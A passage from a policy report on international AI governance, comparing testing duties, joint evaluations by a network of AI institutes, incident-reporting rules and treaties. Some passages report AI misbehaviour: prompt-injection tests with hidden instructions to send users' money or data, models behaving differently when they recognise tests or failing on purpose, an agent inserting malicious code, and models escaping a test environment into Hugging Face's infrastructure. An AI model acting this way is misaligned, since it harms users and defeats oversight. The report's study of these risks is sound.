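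The paper is inconsistent about the Korean article, because its summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty of this kind. A likely reason is that the article requires businesses only to make an effort to have high-impact AI verified or certified in advance. A company that tried and failed would have complied, so South Korea is at best a borderline case of a binding duty.

Companies mostly check themselves. Of the 136 provisions, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice. A developer knows its model best and can test it throughout training, but it also loses money if it finds a reason to delay the release.

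Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators, but that people question both the science and the evaluators' independence. A company can influence the result without interfering in the test if it chooses the evaluator and decides what the evaluator may see. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) adds that access alone does not guarantee useful results. For example, an evaluator with full access for two days may learn less than one with limited access for two months.

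The provisions name sixteen kinds of check, but most don't specify a threshold, a benchmark or what counts as failure. Safety testing is the most common, appearing in 21 provisions. Only two provisions, one in the EU's code and one in a British document, mention tests of uplift. Four deal with whether people can stop or override a system.

Two governments can both require "safety testing" and still disagree about which results are acceptable. If a model gives harmful answers to 3% of dangerous requests, one regulator might consider this a good result and the other a reason to ban the model, and both could be applying their own rules correctly. The EU and California leave much of this decision to providers, which set their own limits and have to explain them. China sets numerical limits itself, but mainly for forbidden content.

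Governments agree that testing matters, but their rules often use the word to mean different things. It can refer to a check of a model's abilities, its answers or a company's paperwork. The rules also differ on who does the testing, which may be the developer, the buyer or the state. They are weakest on enforcement. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the sample with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds.

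The World Internet Conference found a similar weakness in a different sample when it assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI by August 2026. Most did fairly well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical safety, evaluation and verification.

Another problem with risk assessments is that developers often don't have to share the results with regulators, who can't act on a danger that only the developer knows about. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not.

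### Three joint tests by an international network

Government testing bodies have made more progress on shared testing methods than legislatures have on shared legal duties. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network, which does not include China, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* links the new name to a greater focus on measurement and reports that the United Kingdom now coordinates the group.

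The network has run three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Leaders | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model's general knowledge, invented answers and skills in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Whether agents leak information, help with fraud or can carry out cyberattacks |

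Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first testing exercise as a proof of concept. The United States helped lead that exercise but is not among the participants listed for the second in the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), or among those listed for the third.

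The third exercise was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its part on leaks and fraud. The testers selected 79 tasks on each of these two risks, and the participating institutes translated them from English into eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools, such as an email program that sent nothing, so that a mistake could not hurt anyone.

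Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. In a third group, the risk was accidental. For example, the user asked the agent to post messages from a file, and one message included a password. People who knew the language then judged everything the agent had done, including its reasoning and tool use.

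UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly more than in the other languages overall. But this varied by model and type of task, and the agents sometimes did worse in English. The better model reached about 57% in its best language and the other about 35%. In an earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best results were around 99%.

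The drop is large, but with a 40% pass rate, agents did not necessarily do harm in the other 60% of cases, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not operate the tools. The exercises also used different models and subjects. The results are a good reason to test agents separately from chatbots, but they don't measure how much more dangerous agents are.

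The method of judging mattered at least as much as the language. Two other models judged the same behaviour and disagreed with the human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases. They were more lenient in most languages. If one country used human judges and another used a model, their results could therefore differ considerably even if the agents had behaved identically. This discrepancy is a problem for countries with small institutes, because human judges are slower and cost more.

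In the cybersecurity part, testers from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU gave two open models the same hacking tasks and varied the settings. More randomness in the answers made one model less successful but hardly affected the other. Doubling the limit on text processed per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. Faults in the test computers appeared in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed and may have caused some of those failures, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

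The network drew on this experience for its guide of July 2026. The guide advises evaluators to score all answers in the same way, but to adapt the instructions to each model when testing the most it can do. It also advises them to record the settings, the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards were on. With this information, another country's institute could repeat the test or work out why its own result differed. The guide covers only automated tests of models, and the network plans to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

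### Models that recognise tests

Common testing methods are less useful if a model behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names, an inbox with only three emails or a temptation that is too convenient. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people.

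Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. A model can behave differently in tests without planning to deceive anyone, since it may have learned in training that certain kinds of situation call for especially careful behaviour.

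Suppose the British institute tests an agent in 100 scenarios and it misbehaves in two. If the agent recognised 50 of the scenarios as tests and misbehaved only in the other 50, the rate in real use might be closer to 4% than 2%. The institute could correct for this if it knew which 50 the agent had recognised. But NAAIMES points out that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet have an established way to measure this.

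The problem is worse for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it can do. A model that solves a difficult hacking task has the ability, whether or not it detected the test. A model could still hide an ability by failing on purpose, but evaluators can make this harder by retraining it on similar tasks or rewarding success.

More realistic scenarios would help, and so would comparing test results with records of real use, although those records raise privacy problems. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents another approach. Cryptographically secure environments can keep the questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator. This could let institutes in different countries test a model without trusting its developer or one another. It prevents a developer from training a model on the questions,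 but it does not stop the model from detecting clues in them.

A government that relies on another country's tests can trust bad results more than good ones. If Kenya learns that a model helped British testers steal data, it can act on the finding once it has ruled out a faulty test. A good result is weaker evidence that the model is safe in Kenya, especially if Kenyan users speak Kiswahili and the British testers used only English.

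## Reporting of serious incidents

Tests before release miss some faults because millions of users do things that no tester tried. Governments could learn about these faults from incident reports. They broadly agree on what a serious incident is, but few require AI companies to report one.

### Serious incidents and near misses

The OECD's definitions are the closest thing to a common vocabulary. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. An incident is serious if it leads to at least one of the following:

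- a person's death, or serious harm to people's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD counts harm to mental health as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on the OECD's website, opens with the case of a woman who lost about €830,000 to fraudsters posing as the actor Brad Pitt. Her loss makes the case an incident, but the OECD lets each jurisdiction decide how bad the harm must be for an incident to count as serious.

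A near miss is an event that could have led to an incident but did not, and the OECD counts it as a hazard. One occurred in the British test of July 2026, when an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and a volunteer rejected the code. Near misses can reveal the same faults as accidents, before anyone gets hurt.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers nearly the same harms, because the OECD aligned its wording with the definition then proposed for the act. California's Senate Bill 53 uses a narrower term, the critical safety incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists its four kinds: unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls.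 Only the last can count before anyone is harmed, and it must materially increase catastrophic risk and must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

The British near miss would probably not meet the EU's or California's definition, because nobody was harmed and the agent deceived a volunteer rather than its developer.

### The four parts of a reporting duty

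Schwab and colleagues explain that a reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Without a clear trigger, a company can decide that nothing reportable happened, and without a deadline or a consequence, it can delay its report or never send one. The GDPR has all four parts. A company must notify the data protection authority of certain data breaches within 72 hours, and the authority can fine it if it doesn't.

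| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable models | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | National authority | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Fines |
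| California, Senate Bill 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police | Damage to networks, systems or data above a set size | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Penalties under existing laws |
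| India, cyber incident rules | CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted attacks | 6 hours | Fine or prison under the IT Act |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial supervisor | AI incident that could become a systemic risk | Immediately | None |
| Brazil, courts' resolution on AI | Another public body | Adverse event with generative AI in the courts | 72 hours | Corrective orders |

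Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that deployers must tell the provider about a serious incident, within 24 hours under the draft. But Article 73 applies to almost nothing yet because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can already enforce Article 55. Signatories of the code of practice also have fixed reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days.

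California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company must then inform an appropriate authority, such as the police.

China's incident-reporting rules, in force since November 2025, cover software faults as well as attacks. A chatbot that exposed the personal data of more than a million people would therefore trigger a report, but one that gave dangerous medical advice normally would not. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content they discover. India's six-hour reporting rule, from 2022, covers cyber incidents in general, and newer guidelines from CERT-In extend it to attacks that use AI to exploit software flaws.

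Schwab and colleagues found no channel for reporting serious incidents in South Korea's Framework Act. Voluntary guidelines instead cover reporting by financial companies, which would report through the system they already use for other financial incidents. A draft rule under the act may close part of this gap.

Companies already know the existing reporting channels, and the regulators that run them already have powers over those companies. But these channels were designed for other events, such as data breaches, outages or suspicious payments, so an AI failure that involves none of these may go unreported however much harm it does. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority partly addressed this by telling banks to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes gives them grounds for suspicion.

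In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report of this incident but may not require reports of future ones. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, so it evidently did not yet have complete information.

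### How few duties are complete

In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no reporting duty at all.

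Only six of the 27 provisions set a deadline in hours or days, and 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Only three set such a deadline and state a consequence: Article 73, the Brazilian courts' resolution, and Article 75(1a) of the AI Act, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added. Article 75(1a) requires providers of certain high-risk systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, to report directly to the AI Office. Because both EU provisions cover high-risk systems, only the Brazilian resolution can have much effect today, and it covers only courts.

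The study counted only rules aimed at general-purpose AI. India's total therefore includes the newer CERT-In guidelines, which state no penalty themselves, but not the older cyber rules behind them. This somewhat understates the number of complete duties, although the older rules would not cover most harm that does not involve a computer system.

Providers are also rarely required to report incidents. Nine of the provisions apply to them, but only three of those are binding and in force, all in the EU. Elsewhere, the duty falls on organisations such as banks, platforms and public bodies, which may know that a product failed without knowing what went wrong in the model.

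No jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's code defines them, but a provider normally reports one to the AI Office only if it concludes that the near miss seriously undermines the safety case for its model. South Korea's guidelines are stricter because they call for a report whenever a systemic incident may occur, but companies can ignore them without penalty.

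### The same injury in four countries

Suppose an American company updates its popular chatbot, and the new version misplaces a decimal point when it converts doses of a common medicine. In each of four countries (Germany, the United States, India and South Korea), 40 people take too much of it. They spend a day dizzy and vomiting, then recover.

| Country | Closest duty | Why the company probably need not report |
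|---|---|---|
| Germany | Article 55 of the AI Act | No individual suffered serious harm |
| United States | California's Senate Bill 53 | Fewer than 50 injuries, and not a kind of catastrophe that the law covers |
| India | Six-hour rule | Nobody attacked or disrupted a computer system |
| South Korea | Financial guidelines | No financial company was involved |

Nobody would have to report any of the 160 cases to an authority. A doctor might see one patient and never learn that a chatbot had suggested the dose. Only the company could connect the cases, and only if enough users complained to it. Automated monitoring might not help, because the answers would look fluent and harmless. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

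If one of the German patients died, the company would have to tell the AI Office. The office would then know about that death, but not necessarily about the illnesses outside Germany. None of the duties in the table would require it to warn the Indian or Korean authorities. Schwab and colleagues found no institution in their sample whose job is to combine reports from different providers and look for patterns.

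Perset and Aranda recognise that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, but neither the AI Act nor California's law has a procedure for adding them up. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that European financial law, by contrast, requires banks to pool computer incidents with the same root cause, and that its criteria for a major incident include effects in at least two EU member states. Under a similar rule for AI, the company would have to treat the 160 cases as one incident in four countries.

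Gomez and colleagues designed an alert system that includes pooling and tested it on ten incidents. It would have triggered a call for international coordination in five of them and a lesser alert in two. It flagged the Grok deepfakes because it pooled the images, each of which would have scored too low alone. The test is a useful demonstration but not independent proof, since the researchers wrote the criteria and chose the incidents themselves.

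Pooling works less well for continuous harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of a mental health crisis. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these crises, but any harm of this kind that it did cause would have no clear beginning or end. Authorities would be flooded if every case had to be reported, but a rule limited to distinct events might never apply. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range and reporting unusual changes. If the range ended at 0.08%, for example, a rise to 0.10% would trigger a report.

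### The OECD's 29 criteria

Reports are easier to compare if authorities all ask the same questions. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria for this purpose. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, approved the framework in December 2024.

The criteria cover the harm and who suffered it, such as children, businesses or trade unions. They also cover the setting in which people used the system, how independently it acted, and whether several systems interacted. People reporting an incident state whether AI caused the harm directly or only contributed to it. They can then choose more specific causes, such as human error, deliberate misuse or people relying on the system too much.

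If all four countries in the example collected reports using these criteria, an analyst could search for the same kind of harm and the same cause, and might find the decimal error within days. However, the framework does not require anyone to report anything. It also lets countries adapt it to their own laws, which makes it easier to adopt but could make the reports less comparable.

The European Commission wants its reporting rules for high-risk systems to align with the OECD's framework, but its draft reporting form differs considerably from that framework. Sidhu and colleagues found that the form focuses on identifying the product, for example by serial number and software version, and leaves the definitive cause for a later report. It also includes an incident's "end date" without defining the term, so one company might give the day it fixed the fault and another the day the last patient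 recovered.

### Sharing reports across borders

When several countries use the same model, an injury in one can be a warning for the others. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, warned that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur. Sharing incident reports would especially help countries that have no reporting duty of their own or too few staff to investigate.

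Other fields already have rules for reporting and investigating serious incidents. A single case of smallpox anywhere obliges a government to notify the World Health Organization. International aviation rules require investigations of certain near misses, with the aim of preventing accidents rather than assigning blame. The Chinese-led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also treats near-miss reporting and formal sharing arrangements as signs that a country is prepared, so the idea has support beyond Western governments.

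Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to sharing full reports, which could reveal how a company trains its model or filters its answers, but another country rarely needs that much detail. For the dosing error, it would only need to know the product, the version, the kind of mistake and whether the company had fixed it. Under California's law, the state's emergency office must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before it passes reports on. The law lists state bodies and the federal government as possible recipients, but no foreign government.

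The security objection is harder to answer, because a report that explains how somebody made an agent steal data also shows others how to do it, and the government that receives it may run hacking operations itself. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that these reports also reach China's Ministry of State Security. Governments could reduce the danger by sharing details only after the company has fixed the flaw, but other users of the model would remain exposed in the meantime. Proposals to put incident sharing in a new accord would therefore need separate rules for accidents and for attacks that others could repeat.

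Companies may also avoid reporting incidents because a victim could use the report against them in court. India's AI guidelines address this by proposing a national incident database to which companies can report without the threat of a penalty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven basic design choices. Anonymity encourages people to report, but it makes follow-up questions difficult, and an authority can hardly fine a company for not reporting if it doesn't know which companies have reported.

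A law can instead penalize companies for failing to report an incident while preventing their reports from being used as evidence against them. The company in the example would be fined if it hid the dosing error, but the injured patients could not use its report in court. They could still sue over the error and prove it with their own chat records. If they could not sue, a careless company could escape responsibility just by reporting promptly.

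## Regional and international agreements made so far

Governments have concluded many agreements on AI since 2023, but most are non-binding. Only EU law sets detailed duties for companies and enforces them through courts and fines. Governments would need an agreement to share incident reports across borders.

### EU law and its courts

The AI Act applies directly in all 27 EU member states, so national legislatures do not have to copy it into their own laws. It contains most of the measures that other agreements only recommend, including bans, marks on synthetic content, risk assessments, tests and incident reports. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

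The EU can enforce its AI Act against governments as well as companies. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for choosing the authorities that enforce the act. The Commission can take these states to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually fine them. A company that the Commission fines can ask the EU's courts to cancel the decision.

Other regions could not easily copy this arrangement. European governments had spent decades building shared courts and a shared market before they needed rules for AI, and had already accepted that a majority could outvote them on such rules. No other regional organisation has used comparable powers to regulate AI.

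### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drafted the first binding treaty on AI. According to the Council of Europe (2025), its members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven non-member states, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. China, India, Brazil, Russia and the African states took no part.

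The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty by 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. After it gets them, it must wait three months and then takes effect on the first day of the next month, so it cannot be in force before February 2027. Switzerland was still discussing its path to ratification in September, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify it under President Trump.

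The treaty's text, from the Council of Europe (2024), requires the parties to:

- protect equality, privacy and democratic processes when they or others use AI
- ensure adequate transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content
- take measures to assess and reduce risks, and require tests before first use "where appropriate"
- consider whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium
- give people a way to complain if AI violates their human rights.

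The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Its duties apply in full only to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

If a welfare office, a bank and an intelligence service all used the same chatbot, the treaty would cover the welfare office's use in every country that ratified it. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies such as the bank, while Ukraine has chosen other measures for them. Neither country would have to apply the treaty to the intelligence service if it used the chatbot for national security. The treaty excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

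Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the convention for being unclear about how it covers the private sector, which develops and deploys much of AI. This is a serious weakness for generative AI, because nearly all the major providers are private companies. The unclear coverage was a compromise with governments, including the US government, that had wanted to exclude these companies.

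Each party to the treaty must set up independent oversight at home and report to the other parties within two years, then periodically. The parties can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but the treaty doesn't provide for fines or its own court. The EU, the only party so far, will have to change little, since it has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. The treaty would add more in a country without a general AI law, such as the United Kingdom.

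### Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024. It recommends seven principles, including fairness, privacy, security and accountability, to organisations that design or use AI. A supplement from January 2025 names six risks of generative AI:

- mistakes, and users who treat the system as human
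- inaccurate answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of intellectual property
- loss of privacy and confidentiality
- bias.

The list closely matches the everyday risks that governments elsewhere name. The supplement recommends measures including testing, incident reporting and provenance marks, and follows the structure of Singapore's own framework for generative AI. Both ASEAN documents are voluntary, and ASEAN does not check whether anyone follows them. ASEAN has also been working on a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as an effort to set common rules on digital trade and data flows rather than on AI.

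The African Union, which has 55 member states, endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy names bias, disinformation, surveillance, job losses and threats to African cultures and languages as risks. It calls for governments to write national strategies and rules, but there is no penalty for those that ignore it. It gives at least as much weight to data centres, skills and investment as to these measures.

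About twenty Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration in October 2023. It supports principles such as non-discrimination, privacy and human oversight, and notes that systems trained mostly elsewhere may not represent the region's languages and cultures. It builds on a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation. The declaration is not binding, but it led to further regional meetings and a joint work plan.

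The shared regional declaration evidently did not stop these governments from later joining very different groups when larger powers offered them something more specific. Uruguay has signed the Council of Europe's treaty, while Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed the July 2026 agreement to found a Chinese-led AI organisation. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI.

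### The G7's code for developers

In October 2023, the G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, produced through talks known as the Hiroshima Process. Its eleven actions include testing before release, reporting incidents, securing models against theft, marking synthetic content, and protecting personal data and copyright. Under the code, developers should look for risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. The code covers more of the currently debated risks than the Council of Europe's treaty, but it is voluntary.

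Since 2025, companies have been able to report on their practices by answering an OECD questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Readers can compare, for example, how two developers decide that a model is safe enough to release. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and a company with poor practices can decline to report.

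The G7 updated the Hiroshima Process reporting framework in May 2026. A month later, according to Tanner and colleagues, G7 leaders did not mention the process in their summit texts. Companies can keep reporting without the leaders' attention, but they have less reason to take part if governments lose interest.

### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Supporters of the main text | Notable absences | Emphasis |
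|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None among the participants | Catastrophic harm, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China | Thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | US, UK | Access, sustainability, work |
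| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | None among the largest AI powers | Access, skills, economic growth |

At Bletchley, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or problems controlling them. They promised to identify shared risks and develop policies, but each country remained free to choose its own.

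The Seoul statement was more specific. Ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, for example because it could help people build weapons or evade human oversight. China took part in the meeting but did not join the statement, and Chinese officials do not seem to have explained why. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves.

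The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. The British government considered the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Tougher security commitments might have satisfied Britain but would probably have made the text less acceptable to the United States.

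*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, by the Chinese researcher Yao and colleagues (2026), finds that the Paris and New Delhi summits shifted away from safety towards development, innovation and investment. The New Delhi declaration referred to secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary cooperation. The United States signed it, although the head of its delegation again rejected global governance of AI at the summit. The declaration was about spreading AI, and signing it did not require the United States to accept an international body that would regulate the technology.

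### From UN resolutions to a dialogue open to everyone

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It encourages states to promote risk assessment and testing before deployment, and tools such as watermarks or labels that help people identify AI-generated content. In July, the assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, which the United States supported, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It adopted both without a vote. The resolutions are recommendations and set up no system to check whether states follow them.

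Resolution 79/325 followed in August 2025 and created the UN's scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments, companies and other groups discuss AI governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, that the assembly approved the resolution by consensus, and that the resolution excludes military uses.

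The consensus ended a month later, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council. According to CSIS, the Trump administration believes that international regulation would slow innovation and give China influence, and prefers to spread American technology and standards. In February 2026, the assembly approved the appointment of the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

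The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). This was a large step for the 118 countries that, by the UN's earlier estimate, had no part in the major discussions. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption, growth and liberty. The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) instead lists concerns about harm to children, attacks on power grids, energy and water use, financial instability, and inadequate pay for authors and journalists.

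The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw convergence in four areas, as summarised by the UN:

1. AI promises much for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, so countries need investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, particularly the protection of children from harm.
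4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Harm to children is the only specific harm in the four areas. They include no measure that a company could follow or break, such as labelling or testing. No state signed the summary, because the co-chairs wrote it themselves, so it is evidence of a limited consensus rather than an agreement.

A second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the next co-chairs to seek common understandings on priority areas. According to the article, the main difficulty is that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. Tanner and colleagues add that the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third meeting.

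### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed the organization a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia is the only state to have signed both this agreement and the Council of Europe's treaty.

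The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Magliveras (2026) lists the organisation's purposes: making AI available to all, cooperating on fair terms, closing the gap in access, and dealing with AI's risks together. In this account, the purposes refer to risks only in general terms. WAICO will match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, support training and open-source work, and help members align their rules and technical standards.

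WAICO's founding agreement is binding, but it mainly sets up an organisation. Members will owe annual contributions and must give at least a year's notice before leaving. The provisions that Magliveras describes do not oblige members to label content, test models or report incidents. He suggests the organisation could one day produce binding rules on AI, but this is speculation about how its members might use it.

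Each member has a seat on the council, which tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted. The organisation could therefore act despite some opposition, but outvoted members might leave or ignore the result.

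The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO could start work with very few members. It can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the council approves and the money does not distort its aims. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance when SESEC published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will allow real diversity or spread Chinese-led standards.

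### The G20 and American-led partnerships

At a summit of the Pax Silica partnership in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The partnership's own declaration is non-binding and has 24 signatories, including the EU and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan also signed the WAICO agreement, so a country can join both an American project and a Chinese one.

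Innovation ministers from the G20, which includes both China and the United States, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued a consensus statement on 2 September 2026. Ministers from China, the EU, India, Japan and Britain took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). MeriTalk lists the subjects as innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce development, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains.

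The ministers also adopted three principles for emerging technologies. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reports that they called on countries to avoid rules that would hinder innovation. MeriTalk adds that governments should rely on existing sector rules where appropriate. A finance ministry could therefore apply its fraud rules to an AI adviser without waiting for a general AI law. This works if the existing rules cover the harm, but a harmful chatbot used at home may not belong to any regulated sector.

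The statement is non-binding, so the EU can still enforce the AI Act and China can still require providers to file their services. All three can claim to follow a "risk-based" approach because the term does not specify which risks justify a new rule. The ministers' agreement is therefore good evidence that governments want to benefit from AI, but it gives little indication of how they would restrict it.

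### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is clearer than most summit texts, but neither country gave the other a way to verify that it is being kept. It also concerns a military use of AI, and most of the agreements described here exclude military uses.

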